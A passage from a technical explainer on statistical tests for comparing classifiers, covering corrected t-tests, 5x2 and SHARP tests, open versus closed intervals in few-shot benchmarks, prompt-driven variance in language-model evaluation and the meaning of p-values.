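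O'Connell and Speiser worked out exactly when the correction is right for repeated random splits. Let p be the share of the data used for training and q the share used for testing. As before, T is the variance of the examples' training influence, and C is the covariance between their training and testing influence. To first order, the corrected variance equals the true one only if

2pC = (q − p)T.

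With a 90/10 split, this requires C = −0.44T. Both sides are zero if retraining has no first-order effect, as in the case above. Otherwise, examples that improve the result when tested would have to worsen it when used for training, by exactly the amount this equation requires. If C is zero or positive, the corrected variance is too small. For a single classifier's accuracy, mislabelled examples tend to make C positive because they lower accuracy both when tested and when used for training. In a comparison, T and C refer to the difference between the two classifiers, so their sizes are harder to guess.

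The correction also fails if a researcher first averages the ten folds of each repetition and then enters the 30 averages into the formula, as some studies do. Each average covers all 100 messages, so the averages hardly differ and their correlation is far above 0.1. If their standard deviation were 1.5 points, the corrected standard error would be 0.6 points and t would be about 12. In the simulations by Zeng and colleagues, this version had a high false positive rate.

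### The same test as a probability

Corani and Benavoli developed a Bayesian version of the corrected test. It treats the fold-level differences as normally distributed around an unknown true difference, with equal correlations between them. They proved that the maximum likelihood estimate of this correlation is zero whatever the observations are. Because the correlation can't be estimated from the data in this model, they also use Nadeau and Bengio's value.

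If the laboratory has no prior opinion about the difference, the result is a t-distribution centred on the measured difference, with the corrected standard error as its scale. The probability that A is better is then one minus the one-sided p-value of the corrected test, or 93% for a single run on the 100 messages. The same distribution gives a probability of about two in three that A's lead exceeds 5 points, which a p-value can't provide.

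The probabilities are also easy to combine across datasets. If they were 93%, 80% and 70% on three independent datasets, the probability that A is better on at least two of them would be 91%. But a wrong correlation distorts these probabilities just as it distorts the p-value. After 30 repetitions, the 93% would become 98.5%.

### Five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation

Dietterich's 5×2 t-test avoids overlapping training sets within each run. Each of its five runs splits the data into random halves, trains both classifiers on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves.

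Let D₁ and D₂ be A's leads on the two halves in one repetition. Their difference gives a variance estimate of (D₁ − D₂)²/2. The test averages this estimate over the five repetitions and divides the first lead measured by the square root of that average. It compares the result with a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, so significance requires a value above 2.57.

Suppose the 100 messages give these leads, in percentage points:

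| Repetition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead on one half | 8 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| A's lead on the other half | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The five variance estimates are 8, 32, 0, 98 and 8. Their average is 29.2, and its square root is 5.4 points. The first lead is 8 points, so t = 1.5 and p = 0.20. If the fourth repetition had come first, t would be 14/5.4 = 2.6 and p would be just under 0.05. If that repetition's halves had also been swapped, t would be zero.

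Alpaydın, in *Combined 5x2cv F Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, noticed this problem when comparing two neural networks on eight datasets. On some of them, merely reordering the folds changed the verdict. Alpaydın's F-test removes the arbitrary choice by using all ten leads:

F = (sum of the ten squared leads) / (2 × sum of the five variance estimates).

F must exceed 4.74 to be significant at the 5% level. In the example it is 532/292, or about 1.8, whatever the order. In Alpaydın's simulations on six datasets, the F-test always had a lower false positive rate than the t-test, and it detected more of the large differences. The F-test's derivation still treats the ten leads as independent, although all of them come from the same 100 messages.

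### Tests that use signs or disagreements

The *empirical test of differences*, which a few brain imaging studies have used, does not use a standard error. The laboratory counts how many fold-level differences favour the classifier that wins less often, divides by the total and doubles the result. In the example, one of the ten folds favours B, so p = 2 × 1/10 = 0.2. If 30 of the 300 differences from repeated cross-validation favoured B, p would still be 0.2.

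Repeating the cross-validation can't make this test's p-values too small, but it can't give the test much power either, because the p-value depends on the spread of single folds even though the average over all folds is much more precise. With a standard deviation of 9.5 points and roughly normal differences, A would need a lead of about 19 points for significance, compared with about 10 points in the corrected t-test on a single run. Zeng and colleagues show that the test is conservative whenever the between-fold correlation is at most 0.5. For the same reason, an interval from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the fold-level differences is too wide.

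McNemar's test gives p = 0.14 for the 100 messages if the disagreements split 12 to 5, as in the earlier example. The corrected t-test happens to give the same p-value, but the two tests don't account for the same sources of variation. McNemar's test was designed for two already trained classifiers and one held-out set. After cross-validation, the 100 predictions come from ten versions of each classifier, and the test doesn't account for the correlations that training creates between them, so its p-value may be too small here.

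McNemar's test doesn't have this fault on a true held-out set, and Dietterich recommended it for algorithms that are impractical to train more than once. But a small test set may contain too few disagreements between the classifiers for the test to reach significance. It needs at least six, even if all of them favour the same classifier. If A and B disagree on 17% of messages, a laboratory would need about 35 test messages to expect six disagreements.

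Comparing two prompts for a language model is easier. If the laboratory fixed both prompts before looking at the 100 labels, it can apply McNemar's test to all 100 messages.

### SHARP

In May 2026, Zeng and colleagues proposed the Split-HAlf RePeated test, or SHARP, which estimates the correlation instead of assuming it. The laboratory

1. splits its data at random into two halves;
2. runs K-fold cross-validation of both classifiers separately within each half;
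3. averages the fold-level differences within each half, which gives two leads;
4. repeats this J times with new random halves.

No example in one half helps to train or test a classifier in the other. The two leads from the same repetition are therefore independent, while leads from different repetitions are correlated because their halves share examples. Let σ² be the variance of one lead and ρ the correlation between leads from different repetitions. On average, the squared difference between two leads is

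- 2σ² if they come from the same repetition;
- 2σ²(1 − ρ) if they come from different repetitions.

The laboratory can measure both, so it can work out σ² and ρ. An ordinary run of cross-validation provides only the second kind of comparison, because every pair of folds is correlated. With both values, the variance of the overall average is

Var = σ² [1/(2J) + ρ(J − 1)/J].

Suppose with 60 repetitions, squared differences average 72 within repetitions and 32 between them, in squared percentage points. Then σ² is 36, ρ is 0.56, and the standard error is 4.5 points. We should expect a correlation near 0.5, since two random halves of a dataset share about half their examples. The published test estimates σ² and ρ by a likelihood method that assumes no true difference between the classifiers. Of the versions Zeng and colleagues tried, this one controlled false positives best.

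### How the tests performed

Zeng and colleagues compared SHARP with 12 existing tests in the 420 scenarios they had used to measure the naive t-test's false positive rate. For most tests that allow for dependence, they repeated the cross-validation until they had 300 fold-level differences. To measure power, they shuffled some labels in one of two copies of each dataset, so that one model really was better.

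| Test | False positive rate | Power | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected resampled t-test | clearly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with five folds, 44% with ten | slightly below SHARP | 95% on average with five folds, but very uneven |
| 5×2 t-test | controlled | 28 percentage points below SHARP | close to 100% |
| Empirical test of differences | controlled | lowest of the four | close to 100% |
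| SHARP | controlled | highest | 96% |

The 5×2 F-test also controlled false positives and had more power than the t version, though less than SHARP. So did a bootstrap that trains on examples drawn with replacement, tests on the ones left out, and takes percentiles of the resulting differences. A bootstrap that only resamples the fold-level differences and applies a t-test to them had too many false positives because it again assumes independence.

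A test's false-positive rate counted as clearly above 5% only if the test found at least ten false differences in a scenario's 100 samples, so a true rate of 7% would usually have gone unnoticed. A test with a true rate of exactly 5% would have reached that threshold by chance in about 3% of such scenarios. The corrected test's 19% and 44% are well above that, but they measure how often its rate exceeded 5%, not by how much. Zeng and colleagues describe the excess as mild.

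They then repeated the analysis, simulating the two models differently. This time the corrected test controlled its false positive rate, had stable coverage and matched SHARP's power. This fits the suspicion that the separate wrong labels in the first set of simulations raised the correlation between folds, because a test that assumes a fixed correlation is less reliable when the true correlation is higher.

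SHARP's classifiers learn from smaller samples than those in the corrected test, so its results also need careful interpretation. Zeng and colleagues measured coverage by taking the average estimated difference over many samples as the true difference. For SHARP, that is presumably the difference between classifiers trained within halves of the data, so the 96% coverage doesn't measure how often the intervals contain the difference between classifiers trained on all the data. The power comparison may also favour SHARP if wrong labels do more harm in small training sets.

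### What halving the data costs with few examples

For a laboratory with 50 labelled examples, the choice of test changes what the classifiers learn from:

| Test | Training examples for each classifier | Training runs for each method |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected t-test, five-fold repeated 60 times | 40 | 300 |
| McNemar's test on a single 40/10 split | 40 | 1 |
| 5×2 t-test or F-test | 25 | 10 |
| SHARP, five-fold in each half, 60 repetitions | 20 | 600 |

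SHARP trains on even fewer examples than the 5×2 tests, because it holds out part of each half. This would rarely matter with thousands of examples, but with only 50, the method that is better when trained on 20 may not be better when trained on all 50. Suppose a flexible classifier, A, rises from 70% accuracy with 20 training examples to 85% with 50, while a simple one, B, rises from 75% to 80%. SHARP would tend to favour B, and with a large enough test it could do so with a very small p-value. The standard error would be right for the comparison at 20 examples, but the laboratory wanted to compare the classifiers at 50.

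With five labelled examples per class, the method barely works. One half gets three examples of a class and the other gets two. The half with two allows only two-fold cross-validation if each fold is to contain the class, so the classifiers there learn from one example, and a study of 5-shot classifiers would partly measure 1-shot classifiers. Zeng and colleagues left out samples of 100 handwritten digits because, with ten classes, they couldn't guarantee that every class would appear in every test fold after halving. None of their samples had fewer than 100 examples, so their simulations don't cover most few-shot datasets.

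They name the reduced sample size as SHARP's main limitation and consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative, especially for small samples. In few-shot studies, the corrected t-test gives a roughly right standard error for nearly the right training size, while SHARP gives a better standard error for half that size. The corrected t-test seems preferable when the methods are likely to improve at different rates as training data grows.

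The loss is smaller for some prompted language models. If each prompt contains eight examples drawn at random from the training portion, halving the data leaves 20 examples to choose from instead of 40, but the number of shots stays the same. The main drawback is then computation, because 60 repetitions require classifying 3,000 items with each method, compared with 250 for the 5×2 tests.

### Stable models can make an unstable comparison

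The naive item-level interval has been proven valid for one target, the average accuracy of the K classifiers fitted in a run, provided that training is stable. That proof may not cover the interval for the difference between two models, even if both are stable. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, proved that the comparison can lack the required stability even when each model has it.

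The proof behind the interval requires the ratio

n × (loss stability) / σ²

to approach zero as the training set grows. The loss stability measures how much the results change when one training example is replaced, and σ² is the variance of the item-level results after averaging over training sets. For a single model, σ² stays roughly constant because some items are always harder than others. For the difference between two similar models, most of that variation cancels out, and σ² can shrink faster than n times the loss stability, so that the ratio grows.

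Bayle and colleagues studied the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets some weights to exactly zero, and a simpler relative called soft-thresholding. They compared two versions of the same method with slightly different penalties. The data were as well behaved as possible, with a truly linear relationship, independent normal features and normal noise, but at least one feature had no effect on the outcome. For soft-thresholding, the quantities change with the size of the training set as follows:

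| | One model | Difference between two versions |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | constant | proportional to 1/n² |
| Loss stability | proportional to 1/n² | at least of order 1/n^2.5 |
| Ratio that must approach zero | proportional to 1/n | grows at least as fast as √n |

The trouble comes from the irrelevant features, whose estimated weights lie close to the threshold below which the method sets them to zero. Replacing one training example moves a weight by about 1/n, while the weight varies by about 1/√n from dataset to dataset. So roughly one replacement in √n pushes a weight across the threshold. When that happens, the gap between the two versions changes by about 1/n, which is as large as the gap itself. The average squared change is therefore about 1/n² × 1/√n, or 1/n^2.5.

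The theorem shows that the stability condition fails, but not that the intervals are wrong. The evidence for that comes from Bayle and colleagues' simulations, which used ten features, six of them irrelevant, and datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The intervals for a single model had accurate coverage. The intervals for the difference between two models were too narrow and remained so as the datasets grew. Choosing the penalty by an inner cross-validation, as researchers usually do, led to the same result.

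These results are for regression with squared error, and Bayle and colleagues make no claim about other methods. Comparisons of ridge regression, whose penalty shrinks weights without setting them to zero, were an exception and stayed stable in their simulations, as did comparisons of soft-thresholding when every feature mattered. For few-shot classifiers, the result is a warning about comparing near-identical versions, such as two regularisation strengths on the same frozen features. If two versions with about 85% accuracy disagree on only 2% of items, the variance of their item-level difference is about 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the item-level results of one version. Instability that is harmless when measuring one classifier can therefore be large relative to the difference between two.

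The laboratory can instead compute a 97.5% interval for each classifier and combine them into a safe but wide interval for the difference. Its lower end is A's lower end minus B's upper end, and its upper end is A's upper end minus B's lower end. If both original intervals are valid, the combined interval contains the true difference at least 95% of the time. With accuracies of 85% and 78% on the 100 messages, the interval for A's lead runs from −10 to 24 points. The method loses the precision that usually comes from testing both classifiers on the same messages.

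### Estimating the correlation by resampling

Fava (2026), in *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity*, proposed in October 2026 to keep the original comparison and estimate the missing correlation separately. The method applies to two-fold cross-validation. With 100 messages, the laboratory first trains A and B on each fold of 50 and tests them on the other, as usual. It then

1. draws 25 messages at random from each fold and trains a new A and B on each group of 25;
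2. tests each new pair on the opposite fold, and subtracts A's lead on the 25 messages that were not drawn from its lead on the 25 that were;
3. scales the two resulting numbers by their standard deviations and multiplies them;
4. repeats this several hundred times and averages the products.

The drawn messages in one fold have trained the pair that is tested on the other fold. If using the same messages for training and testing links the two folds' results, the two numbers tend to rise and fall together, and their average product is positive. Without such a link, it is close to zero. The average estimates the correlation ρ, which then enters the standard error:

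SE = √[(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / (2n)],

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the item-level differences in the two folds.

Fava tested the method with random forests and small neural networks on 1,000 and 2,000 simulated examples whose outcome was pure noise. Each test compared the model's squared error with that of predicting the average. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true difference 94.2% to 95.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% to 92.8% when Fava set the correlation to zero. If the errors are normally distributed, the coverage at zero correlation implies true correlations from about 0.2 for one neural network setting to about 0.8 for one random forest setting, so no single assumed value could suit both.

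The intervals are for the average difference between the two fitted pairs of models, not for the difference between the training procedures. They also depend on a condition that Fava calls *locality*, meaning that replacing a training example should mainly change predictions for similar items. This is plausible for random forests or nearest neighbours, but doubtful for methods with a few shared parameters, where one example can affect every prediction. In nearest class mean on frozen features, for example, each training example shifts a class average and with it the whole boundary between classes.

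Small samples are a further obstacle. The resampling step trains on a quarter of the data, which was at least 250 examples in Fava's simulations. A laboratory with 50 labelled messages would train on about 12, and would have to assume that classifiers trained on 12 messages are as correlated with each other as those trained on 25.

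## What do the intervals in few-shot benchmark tables leave out?

Researchers who propose a new few-shot method usually test it on hundreds of small tasks drawn from a larger labelled dataset, so they rarely depend on just 50 labels. Their tables often report margins of only half a percentage point or one point. Those margins are correct, but for a narrower question than most readers have in mind.

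### Hundreds of episodes from one dataset

To test a 5-way 5-shot image classifier, researchers typically

1. pick five classes at random from the dataset;
2. draw 20 images of each class, five for the support set and 15 for the query set;
3. train the classifier on the 25 support images and record its accuracy on the 75 query images;
4. put all 100 images back and start again, until they have 600 episodes or more;
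5. report the average accuracy ± 1.96 s/√T, where T is the number of episodes and s is the standard deviation of their accuracies.

Researchers still use this approach, though the details vary. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws 600 episodes from each of ten datasets and reports 95% intervals.

Because the images go back, they recur. The test part of DTD, a collection of texture photographs, has 840 images. Six hundred episodes need 60,000, so the average image appears in about 71 episodes. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*, applied this procedure to logistic regression on features from CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. The accuracy was 79.59% ± 0.52. That margin implies a standard deviation of about 6.5 points between episodes, so the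 margin for any other number of episodes is easy to work out:

| Episodes | 100 | 600 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in the dataset | 840 | 840 | 840 | 840 | 840 |
| 95% margin | ±1.3 points | ±0.52 | ±0.28 | ±0.13 | ±0.04 |

As with repeated cross-validation, a researcher can make the interval as narrow as the computing budget allows without collecting a single new image.

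### New episodes or new data

Lafargue and colleagues call this a *closed* interval. It gives the likely range of results if someone drew new episodes from the same images. An *open* interval gives the range if someone collected new images from the same source, which is usually the more interesting question. The variance of the average accuracy has a part for each:

Var(average) = v/T + u.

Here v is the variance between episodes drawn from one fixed dataset, and u is the variance that remains after averaging over every possible episode, because another set of 840 images would have been slightly easier or harder. Adding episodes shrinks v/T but does not change u, and the closed interval accounts only for v/T.

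To get an open interval, Lafargue and colleagues stop putting the images back. Their sampler

1. picks five classes at random from those that still have at least 20 images;
2. draws 20 images of each and removes them from the dataset;
3. continues until fewer than five classes have 20 images left;
4. computes the interval from the resulting accuracies, with a multiplier from the t-distribution.

No two episodes share an image, so the usual formula applies. But DTD's 840 images are enough for at most eight episodes of 100. These are the results for logistic regression on CLIP features:

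| Dataset | Test images | With reuse (closed) | Without reuse (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | 70.86 ± 0.88 | 74.78 ± 1.89 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| MSCOCO (common objects) | 151,545 | 72.27 ± 0.78 | 67.97 ± 0.63 |
| Quickdraw (drawings) | 7,710,295 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

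On DTD the open interval is almost nine times as wide as the closed one. Across all nine datasets, two encoders and two ways of fitting the classifier, the open intervals are on average about four times as wide. (The text of the paper puts the ratio at 3.8 but states it the wrong way round, as if the closed intervals were wider.)

The order reverses on the two largest datasets, where the open sampler can draw more than 600 episodes before it runs out of images. On Quickdraw, a margin of ±0.36 corresponds to about 2,000 episodes, assuming the spread between episodes is the same as when images are reused. Six hundred episodes use less than 1% of Quickdraw's images, so few images recur, and the closed interval is also a reasonable estimate of the open one.

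### What the open interval measures

The ±4.50 on DTD is the margin for an average over at most eight episodes, not for the 79.59% from 600 episodes, which makes fuller use of the same 840 images. Apart from the small noise v/T, averaging over many overlapping episodes is at least as precise as averaging over one arbitrary set of separate ones. The true margin for the 79.59% is therefore between half a point and about four and a half points, but neither method determines where in that range it falls.

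Open intervals also account for variation from new images better than variation from new classes. The sampler removes images once they are used, but it can reuse a class as long as that class has 20 images left. DTD has 120 images per class but only seven test classes, and every episode uses five of those classes. A claim about textures in general would therefore rest on seven classes.

On Traffic Signs, accuracy is 83% with reuse and 77% without, a gap several times larger than either margin. Both samplers drew from the same 39,252 images, so an unlucky set of images can't explain the gap. It probably arises because the samplers also differ in the mix of classes they draw. The standard sampler is equally likely to select any class. The other exhausts the small classes first, so its later episodes contain only large ones, and if those are harder to tell apart, the average falls. If so, the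 two columns estimate different quantities, and the choice between them matters more than the width of either interval.

### Comparing methods on the same episodes

Open intervals are often too wide to separate two methods. Lafargue and colleagues compared every pair of six classifiers (two encoders, each with three ways of fitting the classifier) on nine datasets, for a total of 135 comparisons. They called a comparison conclusive if the two open intervals didn't overlap, and only 57 were. When they instead ran both methods on the same episodes and computed an interval for the difference, 94 were conclusive.

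Pairing helps with episodes as it does with single test items. In one example from Traffic Signs, the correlation between two methods' accuracies was 0.675. But part of the gain from 57 to 94 has nothing to do with pairing, because requiring two intervals not to overlap is a needlessly strict test. Suppose each method has a margin of ±1 point:

| Rule | Smallest conclusive difference |
|---|---|
| The two intervals don't overlap | 2.0 points |
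| Test of the difference, separate episodes | 1.4 points |
| Test of the difference, same episodes, correlation 0.675 | 0.8 points |

With reuse, 114 of the comparisons were conclusive. The paired test without reuse did not confirm 12 of them and reversed one. On Traffic Signs, the closed intervals favoured fine-tuning DINO (an encoder trained without labels) over nearest class mean on CLIP features. The open intervals overlapped, and the paired test favoured the CLIP classifier.

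Lafargue and colleagues conclude that a method can win on a particular dataset and lose on the distribution it was drawn from. That can happen, but a change in the mix of classes may be a simpler explanation here. This case occurred on the dataset where the two samplers' results differ by about six points. Switching samplers lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned CLIP by 7 points and that of fine-tuned DINO by 9, so the change in the mix probably hurt DINO more. If so, which method wins depends on how much weight the benchmark gives to each class, and no interval accounts for that.

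Pairing alone doesn't turn a closed interval into an open one. If the episodes reuse images, the p-value still falls as researchers add episodes. Luo and colleagues unintentionally illustrate this in their comparison of full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of an encoder's weights, with LoRA, which trains a small number of added ones. LoRA was 0.85 points better on average, and a paired t-test gave p = 9 × 10⁻⁷.

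They report 600 episodes per dataset for this test, but their effect sizes and p-values are consistent only with 50. In a paired t-test, t equals the effect size (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) times √T, where T is the number of episodes. On the texture dataset, an effect size of 0.28 gives their p-value of 0.056 if T is 50, but a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ if T is 600. They found no significant difference on six of the ten datasets, but with 600 episodes and the same effect sizes, they would have found no significant difference on only one.

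Luo and colleagues consider the difference too small to matter in practice. A test of whether LoRA would also win on an eleventh dataset should treat the datasets, not the episodes, as the independent results. LoRA won on nine of the ten datasets, and a t-test on the average differences per dataset gives a p-value of about 0.02.

### How many query images per episode?

Without reuse, every query image has a cost. More of them make each episode's accuracy less noisy but leave fewer images for other episodes. Let S be the number of shots and Q the number of query images per class. The variance of one episode's accuracy is

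α + b/Q,

where α is the variance in how good the episodes' classifiers really are, and b/Q is the noise from testing them on so few images. A dataset of n images gives about n / (K(Q + S)) episodes with K classes each, so the variance of the average is

Var(average) = (K/n) (Q + S) (α + b/Q).

This is smallest at Q = √(Sb/α), which does not depend on the size of the dataset. More shots raise the best Q, both directly and because classifiers trained on more examples differ less from each other, which lowers α.

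Lafargue and colleagues can't calculate α and b in advance for a real dataset, so they tried a range of values. About one query image per class worked best for 1-shot tasks, five for 5-shot tasks and seven for 10-shot tasks, all well below the customary 15. Choosing Q this way modestly raised the number of conclusive paired comparisons, from 94 to 97.

Paired tests also require research groups to use the same episodes and publish the accuracy on each one, because others can't compute the paired difference later from only an average and a margin.

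### Estimating accuracy on a single task

An average over hundreds of tasks measures how well a training procedure performs in general, but a hospital with five labelled scans of each of five diseases needs to know how good its own classifier is. It has no separate query set for testing because it needs all 25 scans for training.

Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested whether a support set alone is enough to estimate a classifier's accuracy. They trained five few-shot methods on three image benchmarks with five ways and five shots, and compared each classifier's estimated accuracy with its accuracy on a much larger query set. The table shows the average size of the error on a single task, over the 15 combinations of method and benchmark.

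| Estimate from the support set | Smallest average error | Largest average error |
|---|---|---|
| Single hold-out | 7 points | 27 points |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 5 points | 14 points |
| Leave-one-out | 10 points | 53 points |
| Bootstrap | 11 points | 43 points |

Five-fold cross-validation did best but was still unreliable. On miniImageNet, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, even the best combination gave an estimate within 10 points of the true accuracy only about half the time.

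The same estimates look accurate when averaged over many tasks. Prototypical networks, which combine nearest class mean with an encoder trained for that purpose, had a true average accuracy of 66.1% on miniImageNet, and 5-fold cross-validation estimated it at 64.0%. On a single task, though, the estimate was off by 9.0 points on average. Most of that error would remain with any method that tests each of the 25 images once. Even if the laboratory had 25 fresh test images, its estimate for a classifier with 66% accuracy would be off by about 7.6 points on average.

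These figures are dated in one respect, because the classifiers in the study were right between 47% and 72% of the time and modern encoders often do much better. At 95% accuracy, an estimate from 25 independent results would be off by about 3.5 points on average. That error is more tolerable, but the hospital could count on it only if it already knew its classifier was that accurate.

Leave-one-out had the same fault here as with the classifier that always predicts the most common label, because the held-out image always comes from the class with the fewest training images left. Some methods are very sensitive to this. MAML, which fine-tunes a network from a specially trained starting point, had a true accuracy of 69.5% on one benchmark, but the leave-one-out estimate was 16.8%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Shimabucoro and colleagues also varied the number of classes in a support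 set of fixed size, and the error grew as the number of images per class fell. Five folds avoid the problem if each fold holds one image of every class.

In these experiments, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings of methods within a task never exceeded about 0.4, so the estimates were not simply wrong by the same amount for every method. Shimabucoro and colleagues then used the estimates to choose a method for each task. On miniImageNet, leave-one-out gave the best choices, with an average accuracy of 64.3%. That was lower than the 66.1% from always using prototypical networks, and a perfect choice for each task would have given 71.4%. On another benchmark, choosing by estimate improved accuracy slightly.

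Luo and colleagues found in 2026 that cross-validation still chooses settings poorly when there are few shots, and it can't be used with one shot because a single example per class can't be split. They avoid the choice by training a classifier with each of several settings and averaging the outputs. On 1-shot tasks from a set of satellite images, nine combinations of learning rates gave accuracies from 42.5% to 71.0%, and the averaged classifier reached 70.2%. This gives the hospital a decent classifier without tuning, but the hospital still doesn't know how accurate that classifier is.

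### What an interval for a prompted language model covers

Researchers who test prompted language models often don't use episodes. They write one prompt with a few labelled examples, run it on a set of test items and compute an interval over those items. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) is a careful example. Dwivedi and Soni asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight examples in the prompt, and computed 95% intervals by bootstrapping over the articles. They measured macro F1, the average across classes of a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed items and false alarms.

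The model Llama 4 Scout scored 0.88 with no examples, 0.69 with one, 0.82 with two and 0.70 with three. The intervals for zero examples (0.83 to 0.92) and one example (0.63 to 0.75) don't come close to overlapping, so the choice of articles can't explain the drop. But the procedure used only one set of examples, in one order, for each number of shots, so the intervals can't show whether giving this model one example harms it or whether this particular example does. Dwivedi and Soni acknowledge that each score belongs to one particular prompt, and they suspect that Scout's scores rise and fall because of the specific examples.

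If a laboratory intends to use exactly that prompt, the interval leaves out nothing important, because a fixed prompt makes the model a finished classifier. The trouble starts when a paper draws a conclusion about *k*-shot prompting in general. The variance is then

Var = θ(1 − θ)/n + w,

where n is the number of test items and w is the variance between prompts that the researcher might equally well have written. With a single prompt, w doesn't shrink as n grows. Suppose the average accuracy is 85% and different sets of examples move it by a standard deviation of 3 points:

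| Test items | 95% margin over items | How often it covers the average over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.0 points | 87% |
| 400 | ±3.5 points | 68% |
| 2,000 | ±1.6 points | 39% |
| 10,000 | ±0.7 points | 18% |

A bigger test set makes the interval more misleading for this target, because the interval narrows around the accuracy of one prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulations based on real chatbot comparisons.

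### How much do examples, wording and seeds matter?

The size of w varies greatly from case to case. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, drew five sets of examples for a model that answers questions about videos. With one example in the prompt, the measured accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. A paper that used only the best draw would have reported a gain of 16.1 points over a prompt with no examples. The average gain over the five draws was 5.9 points, with p = 0.13 and a 95% interval from about −3 to 14.

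That spread exaggerates how much the answers changed, because the examples also went to a second language model that judged whether each answer was right. On a sample of 200 questions, the answers were identical across all sets of examples, and only the judge's verdicts differed.

The judge is itself a few-shot classifier with two classes, right and wrong, so the sample gives a cleaner measurement. With four examples in its prompt, it agreed with human annotators on 59% to 68.5% of the 200 answers, depending on which of four sets of examples it had. Its bias varied more. It marked 55% to 58% of the answers right with three of the sets, close to the annotators' 56.5%, but 86% with the fourth, in which three of the four examples were labelled right.

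The order of the examples can also affect accuracy. Dwivedi and Soni cite earlier work in which reordering the same examples changed accuracy by up to 30 points, so they kept the order fixed. This makes their comparisons cleaner, but their intervals leave out the variation between orders.

The wording of the instructions seems to matter less in recent tests. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, four wordings gave Messing accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) also reports a small but measurable effect. However, Messing cites an older experiment in which formatting alone produced a spread of 76 points. In two of Messing's applications, where language models rated the safety or the political leaning of texts, the naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In the safety ratings, most of the variance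 they left out came from the choice of judge, which isn't a factor when researchers score a classifier against known labels.

Accuracy also varies between repeated runs of the same prompt. Dwivedi and Soni set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero and treat the answers as exactly repeatable. But Messing cites measurements at temperature zero in which differences in computing infrastructure still made accuracy vary between runs, with a standard deviation of up to nine points. Researchers who run each item once per wording, as in *Brittlebench* (2026), can't separate this noise from the effect of the wording, so their estimate of that effect is only an upper bound.

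For classifiers that involve training, the intervals also leave out variation between random seeds. Few papers state what their intervals omit, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that its intervals reflect variation between test items but not between training seeds or in the labels that a judge model assigned.

### Giving each test its own examples

*FLEX*, a 2021 text classification benchmark by Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, accounts for the choice of examples by drawing 90 few-shot episodes from each of 12 test datasets. Each episode has its own training examples and about 470 test items on average, so an interval over the episodes includes the variation from the examples. On news headlines, the accuracy of their model had a standard deviation between episodes of 13.4 points with one example per class and 6.0 points with five. Averaging over 90 episodes gives a margin of ±2.8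 points on the mean accuracy in the one-example case.

FLEX chose 90 episodes by simulation. For true accuracies from 30% to 95%, it generated 1,000 sets of results for each design and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true accuracy. Coverage came within one percentage point of 95% only with more than 60 episodes, whereas several earlier benchmarks had used ten or fewer. Training a model for a new episode took over 100 times as long as testing one more item, so FLEX looked for the best balance between episodes and test items within a fixed computing budget. It also gave every method the same episodes and recommended publishing the individual results so that others could run paired tests. But FLEX reuses items across episodes, so its intervals are still closed.

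A prompted model needs no training, so a researcher with 200 test articles and a large pool of labelled ones can draw new examples for every test article. This takes 200 calls to the model, the same as with one fixed prompt. The 200 results are then nearly independent, and the ordinary interval over items covers the average accuracy of prompts with randomly drawn examples. With a pool of only 50 labelled articles, the same examples would recur across prompts, and the interval would again be too narrow.

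## What does a p-value below 0.05 mean after many models and settings have been tried?

The laboratory with 100 messages gets p = 0.045 from its comparison of A and B. This means only that if the two classifiers were equally accurate and the test were valid, a gap at least this large would appear in 4.5% of such experiments. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reviews 55 studies of how researchers, teachers and students interpret such results, and reports widespread errors even among people with advanced statistical training.

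The probability that two classifiers are equally accurate depends partly on how many of the methods people test are real improvements, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to read p as that probability. Suppose a field tests 100 new methods, of which 20 beat the baseline and 80 are exactly as accurate as it is. At a threshold of 0.05, a valid test with 40% power would give eight true positives and four false ones, so a third of the significant results would be wrong. If the false positive rate were instead the 19% that Zeng and colleagues measured for t-tests over folds, and power rose to 70%, there would be about 15 false positives and 14 true ones.

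The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the difference. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) used the corrected t-test to compare two probabilistic classifiers, naive Bayes and a refinement called AODE, on 54 datasets. AODE beat naive Bayes by 1.9 percentage points on one dataset and by 7.3 on another, and p was 0.001 on both.

Finally, 1 − p is not the chance that a second study would confirm the result. Suppose A's true lead is the 7 points the laboratory measured, and the naive standard error of 3.0 points is right. A second laboratory with 100 new messages needs a lead of about 6.8 points for significance, so it would find a significant lead only about half the time. The real chance is usually lower, because significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the difference.

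### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

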